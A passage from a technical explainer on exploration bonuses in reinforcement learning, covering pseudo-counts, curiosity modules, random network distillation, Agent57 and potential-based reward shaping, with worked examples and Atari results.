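For the 20-state chain, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 10¹⁸ steps, far more than the million steps of random play. The bound has to cover the worst environment of that size, so it is a poor estimate of the time needed in any particular one. It is useful because of how slowly it grows with the length of the chain. Doubling the length multiplies the bound by four but squares the time that random play needs.

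### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Counting visits works only if states repeat. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each Atari frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible frames. Nearly every frame is new, so nearly every count is zero and nearly every frame earns the same bonus. The agent needs a measure that treats a frame as familiar if the agent has seen similar ones.

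Bellemare and colleagues got one from a density model, a program that learns from past frames how probable any given frame is. For each new frame x, the method works as follows:

1. The density model gives the probability of x, written ρ.
2. The model trains on x once and gives its new probability, ρ′.
3. The agent works out what count would explain the change. If x had appeared N̂ times among n̂ frames, then ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

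   N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

4. The agent receives a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01).

Suppose the model gives a frame a probability of 0.010. If one round of training on the frame raises this to 0.020, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the frame. The bonus is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of 0, about 0.05 for 1 and 0.005 for 100. The formula works only if training on a frame raises the probability the model gives it, since otherwise the pseudo-count is negative or infinite.

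Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then rose roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but it was still lower for rare events than for common ones, which is what a bonus mainly needs.

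In Montezuma's Revenge, their value-learning agent reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, while the same agent without the bonus reached two. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero. These results also depended on training the value estimates partly on the actual return from each episode, which carries a reward back over many steps at once. Without that change, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon deteriorated and its score fell.

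The simple density model predicts each pixel from its neighbours. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), replaced it with a neural network called PixelCNN.

### Prediction error in learned features

Another way to measure novelty is to see how badly the agent predicts what happens next. Predicting raw pixels would be a poor choice. In an example from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, an agent watching leaves in a breeze can never predict where each leaf will be, so it would earn bonuses for watching them for ever. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) tries to leave such things out of the prediction:

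1. A neural network turns each frame s into a list of 288 numbers, its *features*, written φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* receives the features of two successive frames and guesses which action the agent took between them. The inverse model and the feature network train together, so the features come to describe what the agent's actions change. The leaves are no help in guessing the action, so the network has no reason to describe them.
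3. A *forward model* receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts the features of the next frame, s′.
4. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction, times a constant:

   bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η scales the bonus. The forward model trains on everything the agent sees, so its error shrinks in familiar places, and the bonus shrinks with it.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in Doom and Super Mario Bros., but not in Montezuma's Revenge. In a nine-room Doom map, the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. The best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. They found the bonus crucial when the agent started far from the vest. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on the bonus alone got through a significant part of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

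### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, simplified the prediction problem until it had nothing to do with the game. Random network distillation (RND) has three steps:

1. Before training, the designer creates a *target network* f with random weights, which never change. It turns any frame x into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the *predictor* f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the frames the agent sees.
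3. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

   bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor matches them closely on frames like those it has trained on and poorly on others. The target network always gives the same output for a given frame, so the predictor never has to predict a random outcome. This removes one cause of the "noisy television" problem, in which an agent keeps earning bonuses for watching something unpredictable.

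The bonus would vanish even for new frames if the predictor learned to copy the target network perfectly. Burda and colleagues tested for this using images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error fell steadily as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training had not produced a perfect copy, and the error roughly indicated how many similar images the predictor had seen.

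### Adding the bonus to the task reward

The agent maximises the sum

r = task reward + β × bonus

with β again setting the weight of exploration. Like any added reward, the bonus can change which policy is best. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, illustrate this with an empty room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. Under the task reward, the best policy is to walk straight to the coin, but with a large enough β it is to avoid the coin and visit every other square. A bonus that fades with familiarity makes this distraction temporary, provided it fades before the agent's habits become hard to change.

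Most agents learn one value function for the sum of the task reward and the bonus. RND learns a separate value function for each and adds them, which is possible because the total return is the sum of the task return and the bonus return. This lets the designer treat the two returns differently when a game ends. If the bonus return stopped at "game over", the agent would risk losing all future bonuses whenever it tried a dangerous jump, and it would become too cautious. Since the agent can still find new places in the next game, Burda and colleagues include bonuses from later games in the bonus return. The task return has to stop at the end of each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

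Estimating the two returns separately also allows a different discount factor for each. The best combination was 0.999 for the task reward, which may be hundreds of steps away, and 0.99 for the bonus. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 made the agent perform worse. Letting the bonus return carry over from one game to the next increased the number of rooms found but hardly changed the average score. Separating the estimates did not help by itself, since a single estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the game.

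Bellemare and colleagues had already found that an agent's score can depend heavily on what counts as the end of an episode. One of their agents with a pseudo-count bonus averaged 1,127 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, but only 143 when each lost life ended the episode.

After about 2 billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' RND agent averaged 8,152 points. The same PPO agent without a bonus averaged 2,497, and human players average 4,753. An otherwise identical agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next frame's features, as in ICM, scored 400. It had settled at the boundary between two rooms, where chance kept causing prediction errors. The RND agent's average rose to 10,070 when it trained on 1,024 copies of the game at once for a total of 16 billion frames. Even agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the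 rooms, partly because the bonus led them to pick up keys and open doors.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

Pseudo-counts and RND measure novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. Once a state has become familiar, its bonus does not come back, even if the state is on the way to somewhere new. After thousands of episodes in the DoorKey grid, the agent earns almost no bonus in the first room, so if it still hasn't learned to open the door, the bonus no longer leads it back to the door.

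An episodic novelty bonus rewards the agent for each state it has not yet visited in the current episode, even if it visited that state thousands of times in earlier episodes. The bonus therefore keeps encouraging the agent to cover as much ground as possible in every episode, but gives it no extra reason to prefer states it has never seen.

Never Give Up, an agent from Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, multiplies the two. For the episodic part, it keeps a memory of the features of every frame in the current episode and empties it when the episode ends. The features come from an inverse model, as in ICM. The agent compares each new frame with its ten nearest neighbours in memory:

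episodic bonus = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

K measures similarity, from 1 for an identical neighbour to nearly 0 for a distant one, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum serves as a rough count of earlier visits in the episode, so this is the 1/√N bonus again. The full bonus is

bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

where α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the frame's RND error exceeds the average error so far. A frame with average error keeps its episodic bonus unchanged, one that is two standard deviations above average earns triple, and the factor never exceeds 5.

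Since the episodic part never fades, an agent trained on the sum of this bonus and the task reward would never stop exploring. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies at once, each weighting the bonus by a different β from 0 to 0.3. A single neural network computes all of them, taking β as an input. The policy with β = 0 maximises the task reward alone and is the one evaluated. The other policies explore, and the features and skills they learn help the β = 0 policy because all the policies share a network.

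After 35 billion frames, Never Give Up averaged 10,400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as its underlying agent with a plain RND bonus. It outscored the RND version in other games. In Pitfall, it averaged 8,400 points, while the RND version scored about zero. This was the first positive result in Pitfall without demonstrations or hand-made features. In Private Eye, it scored 100,000, compared with 19,500 for the RND version.

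The lifetime factor did not help in every game. With a single policy, removing it cut the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised the score in Pitfall from 9,400 to 15,200. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that many of Pitfall's rooms look alike, so a new room earns little lifetime bonus, and that the on-screen timer makes old rooms look new.

### Choosing how much to explore

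Never Give Up gives its 32 policies equal practice, even those that don't help in the current game. Its successor, Agent57, uses an algorithm called a *bandit* to pick a policy at the start of each episode, based on how much task reward the policies have earned in recent episodes. Each policy has its own β and discount factor. The bandit sometimes picks at random. In several games, it first picked mostly policies with a high β and a lower discount factor, then moved to policies focused on the score.

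Agent57 also uses separate networks for the value of the task reward and the value of the bonus. In the room with the coin, Never Give Up's β = 0 policy performed worse as the maximum β rose, because one network had to represent values of very different sizes. Separate networks made the policy much less sensitive to the maximum β.

With these changes, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It beat the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to do so in the last game, Skiing. Skiing penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run, so the difficulty is credit assignment, and a very high discount factor helped more than any novelty bonus. Agent57 scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly less than its predecessor.

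Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, then built MEME, which beat the human benchmark in all 57 games within 390 million frames. The table shows the average scores in Montezuma's Revenge, with the experience converted to playing time at the console's 60 frames a second:

| Agent | Year | Average score | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning with pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,439 | 100 million | 19 days |
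| PPO with RND | 2018 | 8,152 | 2 billion | 1 year |
| PPO with RND, 1,024 copies of the game | 2018 | 10,070 | 16 billion | 8 years |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | 10,400 | 35 billion | 18 years |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 | up to 90 billion | 48 years |
| MEME | 2022 | 12,437 | 1 billion | 6 months |

The scores are not strictly comparable because the agents use different learning algorithms, and some teams made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action to prevent agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. Under that rule, MEME's score falls to 9,429. Go-Explore, which returns to states it has already reached, scored 43,791 points after 10 billion frames, far more than any of these agents.

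Comparisons with and without the bonus show that it produced much of the early gains in the table. MEME uses the same kind of bonus as Agent57, so the bonus doesn't explain MEME's gain. Agent57 averaged only 200 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 1 billion frames. Kapturowski and colleagues changed how the agent learns from its experience by training all the policies on every episode, reusing old episodes more often and propagating rewards faster through the value estimates. Once training was more stable, a single estimate for the combined reward worked about as well as separate ones.

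## Why do novelty bonuses fail on long tasks?

Novelty bonuses help when unfamiliar states lie on the way to the goal, as they often do in video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction-error bonuses alone. Agents with inverse-model features like ICM's outscored random agents in 75% of 48 Atari games. The researchers suggest this is partly because game designers arrange levels so that players who look for new things also make progress. In tasks that aren't designed this way, seeking novelty may not lead to progress.

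### The noisy television

The *noisy television problem* is named after a thought experiment in which an agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors watches static forever, because it can never learn to predict the static.

Suppose one feature of the picture is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. If the bonus is 0.01 times the squared error and the discount factor is 0.99, watching forever is worth 0.01 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.25. A goal with a reward of 1 has a discounted value below 0.25 when it is 138 or more steps away, so watching is worth more to the agent.

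Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward only for reaching the goal. Agents without a bonus never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

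ICM is meant to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. But when the agent controls a TV with a remote, a change of picture reveals which action it took, so training the inverse model to predict actions can lead it to encode the picture.

The same thing can happen without any randomness. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) tested ICM in MiniGrid mazes where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Turning reveals things the agent could not have predicted from its previous view, so ICM kept rewarding it for turning. The bonus clearly helped in mazes with three or four rooms, but its advantage over plain PPO almost vanished with six.

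RND resists the problem better because its target network never changes. The predictor eventually learns all the pictures if the television has only a few, but the bonus persists if the television keeps showing new ones. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze included a number that changed at random on every step. A PPO agent with RND spent two to four times as long there as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. The noise reduced their success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%, so the distraction did limited damage in such a small maze. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes mazes in which RND coped with one type of noise but performed much worse under another.

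A better approach is to separate what the agent could still learn from what is random. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict both the next observation and its own likely error, then subtracts that likely error from the bonus. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) instead gives a bonus only for observations that are many steps away from those in memory. Firing a weapon changes the screen, but the new view is only one step from the old one, so the agent gets no bonus.

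Another method rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which the agent's predictions improve. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained a second model to estimate how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is

expected log error before the update − log error after it

Static earns almost nothing because the error stays large instead of falling. Hou and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, a simple driving task, by adding an action that could replace the observation with random numbers. With this noise, the share of the state space visited fell from 76.5% to 67% for their agent, from 45.5% to 28% with RND, and from 91% to 13% with inverse-model features. But without noise, four of the six rival methods explored more than theirs.

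These methods deal with randomness, but the agent may still learn things that are irrelevant to the task. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative also has this limit. It rewards observations that push the model's parameters in a consistent direction, which kept ICM useful in the six-room maze, but it cannot distinguish useful learning from memorisation. For example, an agent could steadily memorise the wallpaper in a hundred rooms without getting any closer to the exit.

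### Losing track of a frontier

Uber's Go-Explore paper describes a problem called *detachment*, in which an agent abandons an area before it has finished exploring it. The paper's example has an agent that starts every episode between two mazes, one to the west and one to the east:

1. The agent happens to go west first. The bonuses lead it deeper until it has learned to cross about half of the maze.
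2. Some random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new. It now earns more by going east, so it does this in every episode until it has explored the whole maze.
3. The far half of the west maze still has plenty of bonuses, but the near half has almost none left to lead the agent there. Meanwhile, the neural network has probably forgotten how to cross the near half, because training on new experience overwrites what it learned from old experience.
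4. The agent is back between two areas that earn it almost nothing. It has to rediscover the way west largely by luck.

Detachment occurs partly because the bonus is used up and partly because a neural network's estimates become unreliable for places the agent no longer visits. An agent with a table of values and a good model, like R-MAX, would still have a record of the unexplored states in the west and would plan a route to them. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that lies 50 steps away is still worth about 0.6.

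The two mazes are hypothetical, but *NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in an environment with four corridors. RND agents explored one corridor for a long time and failed to cover the rest. The paper's alternative method, also called NovelD, gives roughly equal weight to every unexplored area.

Slowly restoring old bonuses would bring the agent back to the west maze, but the cycle could then repeat. Training again on stored experience could preserve the route, but the store might have to be very large, which can make training unstable. Uber's solution was to keep an archive of promising states so that the agent could return to them.

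### Failing to get back

An agent that has learned how to reach a distant frontier may still fail to get there, because most agents take random exploratory actions throughout the episode, including on the way to the frontier. Uber calls this failure *derailment*.

Suppose the route takes 200 correct steps and the agent acts at random 1% of the time. The chance of completing the route without a random action is

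0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. With four possible actions, a quarter of the random ones will happen to be right, which raises the chance to about 22%. For a route of 1,000 steps, the chance without a random action is only about 0.004%.

Reducing the random-action rate to 0.2% would restore the 13% chance on the longer route, but the agent would take only about two random actions in 1,000 steps and would discover little when it arrived. The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. A wrong turn in an empty room adds only a couple of steps, whereas in a maze with lava walls or on a narrow ledge in Montezuma's Revenge it can end the attempt.

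Novelty bonuses can also fail when a task requires precise movements. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, simulated a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus found no task reward in a billion frames of training. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so it could not explore the states that required a firm grip. The researchers attribute this mainly to derailment. Their remedy is to return to a known state first, with little or no randomness, and then explore.

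### Balancing the bonus against the task

The bonus weight β has to be large enough to affect the agent's behaviour but small enough that the agent still prefers the task reward. Suppose the agent has time in an episode either to reach a known goal with a reward of 1 or to spend 100 steps in a new area, where each step earns a bonus of 0.1 before weighting. At a discount factor of 0.99, the new area is worth about 6.3β. If the goal is 50 steps away, it is worth 0.61, and the agent prefers it as long as β is below about 0.1. If the goal is 500 steps away, β has to be below about 0.001, and the bonus may then have little effect on the agent's behaviour.

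An unnecessary novelty bonus can hurt performance even on an easy task. In Blad and colleagues' smallest maze, which had two rooms, plain PPO slightly outperformed PPO with ICM. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) found that adding ICM to the task reward in Super Mario Bros. slowed the agent's learning and lowered its final score.

The right weight also changes during training. A prediction error may be large at first and tiny later, and its typical size differs between games. RND therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the returns from the bonus vary. This keeps the bonus on a consistent scale but does not determine how large it should be relative to the task reward. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 without tuning it. The bonus improved scores in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, and they left open how best to combine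 the two rewards.

A changing bonus also makes values harder to learn. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that some bonuses change after every step, so the same action in the same state can earn a different bonus at different times. The agent's value estimates are then always somewhat out of date.

Blad and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the weight of the novelty bonus during training. This suits a task where the agent explores first and then practises what it has found. But on a task with many stages, the agent may need to explore again at each new stage, and a fixed schedule could remove the bonus before the agent reaches the last one. Training several policies with different weights, as Agent57 does, avoids relying on a single schedule but requires more computation.

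### Rewarding danger and delay

Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agents did something in Montezuma's Revenge that they called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers' tentative explanation is that such states are hard to reach, so the agent encounters them less often than safe ones and they continue to earn a bonus.

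A novelty bonus can make an agent cautious. In the curiosity study, the agents received no signal that a game had ended, but they learned to avoid dying simply because it returned them to the familiar start of the game. The same incentive can also lead agents to prolong a game. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. This is harmless in a study of curiosity, but it would be a failure if the aim were to win.

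A designer could add a penalty for damage, but the agent may then learn to stay still, as with crash penalties for self-driving cars. Uber gives the example of a robot searching a disaster area for survivors, which at first is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone. Reducing the bonus once the agent performs well should limit the skull-dancing, but it would also limit further exploration. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave to future work how to separate desirable from undesirable effects on the environment.

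### When every episode has a new map

Many environments generate a new map for each episode. A visit count kept over the agent's lifetime can then be misleading, because exploring the top-left corner of one map doesn't reveal what is in the top-left corner of the next.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, measured this effect in a maze whose walls were made of lava. They based both bonuses on the agent's position. One counted visits over the agent's lifetime, and the other rewarded the first visit to each position within an episode. The average rewards were:

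| Different maps in training | Lifetime bonus | Within-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Within-episode bonuses can fail too. Suppose only one of ten equally long corridors leads to the goal, and an episode is just long enough to explore one. The agent earns the same bonus for any corridor in every episode, so it has no reason to switch after a dead end. In a fixed map with several corridors, agents earned an average reward of 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and only 0.10 with the within-episode bonus.

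Lifetime bonuses can also work on changing maps if they count something that keeps the same meaning from map to map. In the lava maze with a new map every episode, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 when it counted the game's text messages, such as one about finding a key, instead of positions.

RIDE, NovelD and E3B each use a within-episode term. RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's features, and divides by a count so that the agent cannot profit for long from switching something on and off:

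bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

Here φ gives the features of a state, learned using an inverse model as in ICM, and N_ep counts visits during the current episode. In one maze, RIDE's bonus for opening a door was almost three times its bonus for moving forward, whereas RND and ICM rewarded all actions about equally. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without any task reward in mazes of ten rooms. In a fixed maze, RIDE reached the tenth room and RND the ninth. When the maze changed every episode, RIDE still explored all ten rooms, but RND reached only the third.

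NovelD rewards the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory:

bonus = max(RND(s′) − α RND(s), 0), on the first visit to s′ in an episode

RND(s) is the RND error in state s, and α is a constant. With α at 0.5, the agent earns a bonus of 0.9 for moving from a state with an error of 0.2 to one with an error of 1, but only 0.5 for moving between two states with errors of 1. The agent therefore earns most when it moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. Zhang and colleagues report that NovelD solved all the MiniGrid tasks they tested within 120 million steps, while the best earlier method solved half.

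RIDE and NovelD both depend on recognising when a state has occurred before. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that both methods failed to learn in a MiniGrid task without their episodic counts. NovelD also failed in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks, because the observations included a clock, which made every observation new and kept the count at 1. Counting only positions solved a navigation task but failed on a task that required using an object, while counting only messages solved the object task but failed on the navigation task.

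E3B replaces the count with a measure of how different the current features are from those seen earlier in the episode:

bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum covers the earlier states in the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that ensures C has an inverse. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the agent has seen the feature vector (1, 0) nine times. Another (1, 0) earns a bonus of 0.1, but (0, 1) earns 1 because it points in a new direction. If every state has its own separate feature, the bonus is approximately one divided by the number of visits. Training the inverse model does little to make the features include a clock, since the time does not reveal the agent's action.

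E3B outperformed the other methods overall on 16 MiniHack tasks. It used the full observations and did not need a task-specific choice of what to count. A version of E3B that measured novelty over the agent's lifetime did much worse. In the 2023 study, multiplying E3B's bonus by an RND bonus made the agent more reliable across fixed and changing maps.

### What happens as stages are added

Noisy televisions, hazards and changing maps can cause problems even on a single-stage task. Adding stages does not necessarily make these problems worse, but a distraction is more likely to draw the agent away from a distant goal. In the television example, the value of watching static stays at 0.25, while the discounted value of the goal falls with each extra step needed to reach it.

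Derailment becomes more likely as the route gets longer. If each stage takes 50 steps, an agent with a 1% random-action rate completes one stage without a random action 61% of the time, six stages 5% of the time and twelve stages 0.2% of the time. Detachment depends more on branching. It gets worse when new stages open up more areas than the agent can explore at once, whereas a single corridor of any length has only one frontier for the agent to lose track of.

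Stages can also depend on each other, which makes it harder to balance the bonus against the task reward. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any one door. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate rewards for opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus was good enough for local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but did not give the agent enough reason to save keys, which it learned to do only rarely, by accident.

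## Can added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Milestone rewards and novelty bonuses both add to the task reward, and both can change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described one form of added reward that never changes the best policy, and most later attempts to make shaping rewards and novelty bonuses safe build on their result.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

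The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives this shaping reward on top of the task reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. Moving to a more promising state earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much.

Take the version of the DoorKey grid in which the agent can put the key down. Let the potential be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, picking up the key earns 0.099, each further step with the key costs 0.001, and dropping the key costs 0.1. Suppose the agent picks up the key, carries it for one step, drops it and takes one more step to get back into position. The loop is then worth

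0.099 − 0.99 × 0.001 − 0.99² × 0.1 + 0 = 0

With a plain bonus of 0.1 per pick-up, the agent earned more by repeating this loop than by reaching the goal. Now repeating the loop earns it nothing.

### Why every policy keeps its rank

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. Only the two ends survive:

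γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

The ranking of all the other policies also stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, which matters because agents rarely reach the exact optimum. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards allows for this case, in which two rewards rank every policy identically.

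### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse. For any added reward that lacks this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a version of the argument by constructing such an environment.

Suppose two routes lead from one state to the same final state, where the agent then stays. One route is direct and the other passes through an intermediate state. A potential-based reward adds the same discounted total to both. If the added reward is not potential-based, we can choose states for which the totals differ, say by 0.2 in favour of the detour. If the task reward is 0.1 higher on the direct route, the detour's combined total is still 0.1 higher, so the agent learns the detour even though the direct route is better for the task.

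This shows that other rewards fail in some tasks, but not necessarily in all. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against concluding that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The one-time milestone rewards in MineRL, for example, are not. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which course of events the agent prefers, so a designer has to check such milestones against the particular task.

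### What happens when an episode ends

Most training uses episodes that end, and then γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. The agent can influence where an episode ends, so this term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the total including the added reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the first exit whenever γ is above about 0.1.

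The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step would not be enough, because the states just before the exits could differ in potential in the same way.

Under this rule, the agent loses the added reward again by the end of the episode. In the earlier example of a hackable reward, a one-time bonus of 0.1 for getting the key gave policy A a higher average reward than policy B (0.56 to 0.55), although B reached the goal more often. In potential form, the agent gains 0.1 when it gets the key and loses 0.1 when the episode ends, so the averages return to 0.46 for A and 0.50 for B.

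Inaccurate potentials can slow the agent's learning, but they cannot change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses AI models that interpret images to estimate how close a state is to the goal.

### A safe reward may not speed up learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that adding such a reward has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates. Suppose two Q-learning agents go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its starting estimate for every action in each state s is higher by Φ(s). Both agents make the same updates, because the higher starting estimates add the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the temporal-difference error as the shaping reward does. Φ(s) raises the estimates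 for all actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change the differences between them. Agents that choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically.

Potential-based shaping thus acts like a choice of starting value estimates. When the values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends writing the potentials into the table instead. A neural network's starting estimates are harder to set, so shaping may still be useful there. If the estimates start below the true values, the agent may need exponential time to find the goal. In an environment without randomness, estimates that start too high keep the time polynomial, for the same reason that R-MAX's optimism works.

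The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would get from each state. With that potential, the original and added rewards sum to zero on average for the best action in any state and to less than zero for every other action, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But an agent with this function would have little left to learn. Since nobody has the true values, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a paper on training a model to write mathematical proofs, uses this potential to describe what good feedback would look like.

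Designers have to make do with estimates. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's tests, an agent had to visit four flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal, with a reward of −1 per step. Klassen gives their rough potential as

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is a guess at the number of steps the task takes. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to the next flag. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, report that shaping of this kind made the agent learn the sequence faster.

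An added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still mislead an agent early in training. The flag task had no discounting, but with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent in a state with potential −36 would receive an added reward of 0.36 for every step it stood still. Standing still forever would add 36 to its return, as would finishing the task, so the best policy stays the same, but an agent that hasn't yet learned how the task ends has learned only about the 0.36 per step.

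Results on larger systems are modest. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form and mostly design rewards by hand, accepting the risk of bias.

### When a good guess reduces exploration

Gupta and colleagues wanted to know how much experience a designer's knowledge can save. They studied an agent that explores using visit counts and also receives a rough guess Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value. The agent uses the guess in two ways, neither of which is potential-based shaping:

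1. It multiplies its novelty bonus by the guess, giving roughly Ṽ/√N, so it spends less effort on states that look poor.
2. It caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s), where β is large enough that the true value never exceeds the cap.

The cap can rule out whole regions. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a maze, the best route goes left and is worth 0.5, and the caps limit everything on the right to 0.3. An agent that only counts visits has to explore both halves. An agent with the caps also starts optimistic, but after enough attempts its estimate for going right falls below 0.5, while its estimate for going left does not. It then stops going right and leaves most of that half unexplored. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main part of the agent's loss during learning depends on the number of states the guess cannot rule out, not the total number of states.

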